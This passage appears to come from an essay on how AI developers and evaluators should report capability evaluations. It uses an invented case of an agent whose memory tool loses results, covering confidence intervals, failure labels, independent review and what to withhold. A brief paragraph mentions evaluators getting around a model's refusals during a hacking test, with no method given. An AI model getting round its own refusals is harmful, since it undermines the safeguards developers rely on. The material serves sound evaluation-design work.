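In another invented case, a developer wants to claim that its model can't do AI research without help. It has said beforehand that a success rate below 25% would support the claim. Evaluators give the agent a long task, such as making a small language model train faster. The work doesn't fit in the model's context window, so the scaffold has a memory tool that turns old messages into short notes.

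In one run, the agent discovers early that a setting makes training collapse. Hundreds of steps later, its notes no longer include this finding, and it uses the setting again. Its last experiment collapses, and the agent misses the target.

The evaluators find the same problem in many other transcripts, so they change the memory tool. The new version copies every measurement into a table that it never shortens and shows the agent the relevant rows before each experiment. They then repeat the whole test, because if they repeated only the failed runs, some would succeed by luck and make the repair look better than it is.

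| Outcome | Original memory tool | Changed memory tool |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 8 | 16 |
| Lost an earlier result | 30 | 5 |
| Chose poor experiments or misread the results | 50 | 66 |
| Gave up early | 12 | 13 |
| Total runs | 100 | 100 |

The fall in lost results is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 8 to 16 successes could be partly luck. Many agents that remembered their results seem to have failed anyway because they chose poor experiments.

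The public report should give both success rates with their 95% confidence intervals: 8% (4% to 15%) with the original tool and 16% (10% to 24%) with the changed one. If a developer published only the 8% figure, its model would look much further from the 25% mark than the evaluators know it to be.

The report should include the table, with a definition of each label and a measure of how well the labellers agreed. It should state separately that the evaluators judged 30 of the original 92 failures (33%) to be spurious. The label describes what happened in a run, while "spurious" is the evaluators' opinion about how easily someone could fix the failure, and a reader might accept one and reject the other. Here, the evaluators' repair removed most of these failures, which supports their opinion. They should list the runs that ended early as unresolved, since they didn't try to fix those.

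One example would show readers what "lost an earlier result" means. The evaluators should draw it at random from the 30 runs, say so, and paraphrase it: "The agent ruled out a training setting early in the run. Much later, its notes no longer included that result, and it chose the same setting again." A direct quotation would add the format of the notes and details of a private task, which readers don't need.

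Finally, the report should say that the evaluators changed the memory tool because the agent was losing results. The network recommends reporting both the reason for a change and its effect, which the two success rates show.

An independent reviewer should get all 200 transcripts, including the runs with the changed tool, rather than selected excerpts, because the reviewer has to look for things the evaluators missed or left out. The labels should come with reasons and message numbers so that the reviewer can go straight to the relevant part of a long run. The AI reviewers in Hamin and Edelman's work on cheating also provide both.

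The reviewer would check a random sample of labels and confirm that the two tests used the same model, tasks and token limits. They would also check that the new memory tool doesn't give the agent hints about the answer, and ask whether the evaluators had tried other changes that worked better. The reviewer might then attest to having read 40 failed runs, disagreed with three labels and found no difference between the tests apart from the memory tool. That tells readers much more than calling the evaluation "rigorous".

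The public report should leave out how the new memory tool works. The design might improve almost any agent on almost any long task, including the AI research that this test is meant to track, and readers can interpret the 16% without it. The reviewer will see the design at work in the transcripts, so they shouldn't be someone who builds agents for a rival. The evaluators can publish the design once a similar tool appears in a public scaffold, because keeping it secret would no longer protect anything.

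If the changed tool had raised the success rate to 30%, the developer would have to publish that result too and drop its claim, even though readers would then learn how well the repair works.

### Can the public verify the claim?

Readers still have to trust the report, because nobody outside can confirm that 16 runs succeeded, or that a better memory tool wouldn't have produced 40 successes. The attestation helps, since a false claim would require both the evaluators and the reviewer to be mistaken or dishonest. But the developer may have chosen the reviewer, so the report should say who chose and paid them. If the developer also publishes a hash of the transcripts and gives approved researchers access to them, those researchers can repeat the reviewer's work later.

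Readers can't confirm the claim, as the sceptic says, but they can find its weak points. If the evaluators had published only the first column of the table, a reader could have assumed that all 30 agents that lost a result would otherwise have succeeded, which would have put the rate at 38%, well above the mark. The second test measures how many of them would have succeeded.

A reader can ask the same question about the 13 agents that gave up early in the second test. If they had all kept going and succeeded, the rate would have been 29%, which is also above the mark. That's unlikely, but the developer hasn't ruled it out. The evaluators should repeat the test with a scaffold that makes agents continue, or the developer should weaken its claim. If the report had given only the success rate and its interval, which stays just below 25%, readers would have had no reason to ask for either.

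### Does the label give the repair away?

Someone worried about helping rivals could instead object that the report gives too much detail. Any developer who reads "Lost an earlier result" would know to look at its memory tool, and could learn from the table that fixing the problem may double an agent's success rate. The possible gain could be the more valuable information, because it shows a rival that the work is worth doing.

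The evaluators can't avoid this drawback without hiding the rate that readers most need, but it seems acceptable in this case. Developers can see their own agents forgetting things, and a rival would still have to find a change that works. In the text-classification experiment by Lee and colleagues, an automated repairer gained almost nothing from summaries of failures but a lot from full transcripts.

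The evaluators could also test the objection before they publish. They could give several coding agents the original scaffold and ask them to improve it, with half of the agents also getting the draft report. What they publish would then depend on which agents find a repair as good as theirs:

- **Agents without the report find it:** the design isn't much of a secret, and the evaluators can publish it.
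- **Only agents with the report find it:** the report gives too much away, and the evaluators should use a broader label such as "scaffold problem".
- **No agents find it:** the evaluators can publish the labels and keep the design private.

A broader label would keep readers from seeing which problem the evaluators had fixed. The test also would not show what a skilled engineer might do with the report. But the test would replace a guess about harm with some evidence, and no evaluator seems to have tried it.

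### Chemistry, hacking and open-weight models

If an agent were planning laboratory work on a dangerous chemical, the failure label "lost an earlier result" would be fairly safe to publish because it contains no chemistry. A label describing which step the agent got wrong, and how, could save a poisoner months of failed experiments. For such work, a report should publish only broad categories, such as refusals, faulty questions, scaffold problems and scientific errors. Whoever reviews the transcripts should come from a government institute or a biosecurity organisation that can handle them safely.

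Evaluators can still show the public what such a test involves. McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps in a sample answer, but they note that about 600 words of steps are missing, so readers can see how much detail the answer contained. Evaluators could also use made-up examples, as ISED suggests. Because the public can check so little, the developer should have to leave a wider safety margin. For a weapons test, an upper limit of 24% would be too close to a mark of 25%.

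Some weapons tests measure whether people do better with a model's help, and these have causes of failure that a model's score doesn't show. Researchers told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often use the AI less than expected, and some may not realise they can send it photos of their experiments. Labelling such cases in a published report would be harmless and would warn readers that the study may have underestimated the model. STREAM has only preliminary advice on these studies, but NIST is taking comments on draft guidelines for them until 22 February 2027.

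Evaluators can publish more about a hacking test, because attackers can already see where an agent gets stuck. They could reasonably report how many runs reached each stage of an attack. They should keep working exploits private, and withhold details of any unknown security flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. If the failure was fixed by getting around the model's refusals, evaluators should tell the developer first, because the developer of a closed model can still block the workaround.

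With an open-weight model, the public can run the test themselves if the tasks are public. The evaluators should publish the original scaffold and all the settings, which makes an attestation matter less. But the developer can't withdraw the model, and users will keep improving their scaffolds for years. For these models, STREAM requires predictions for the next 12 to 24 months as well as the next three to six. The report on the forgetful agent should lead with the 16%, since users may well find a similar repair.

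If a model's weights are public, withholding the memory design would achieve less, because anyone can experiment with the model. Withholding an explanation of a chemistry error would still be worthwhile, since laboratory experiments are slow whichever model someone uses. The evaluators should tell the developer everything they know about how to fix the failures before the release, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.
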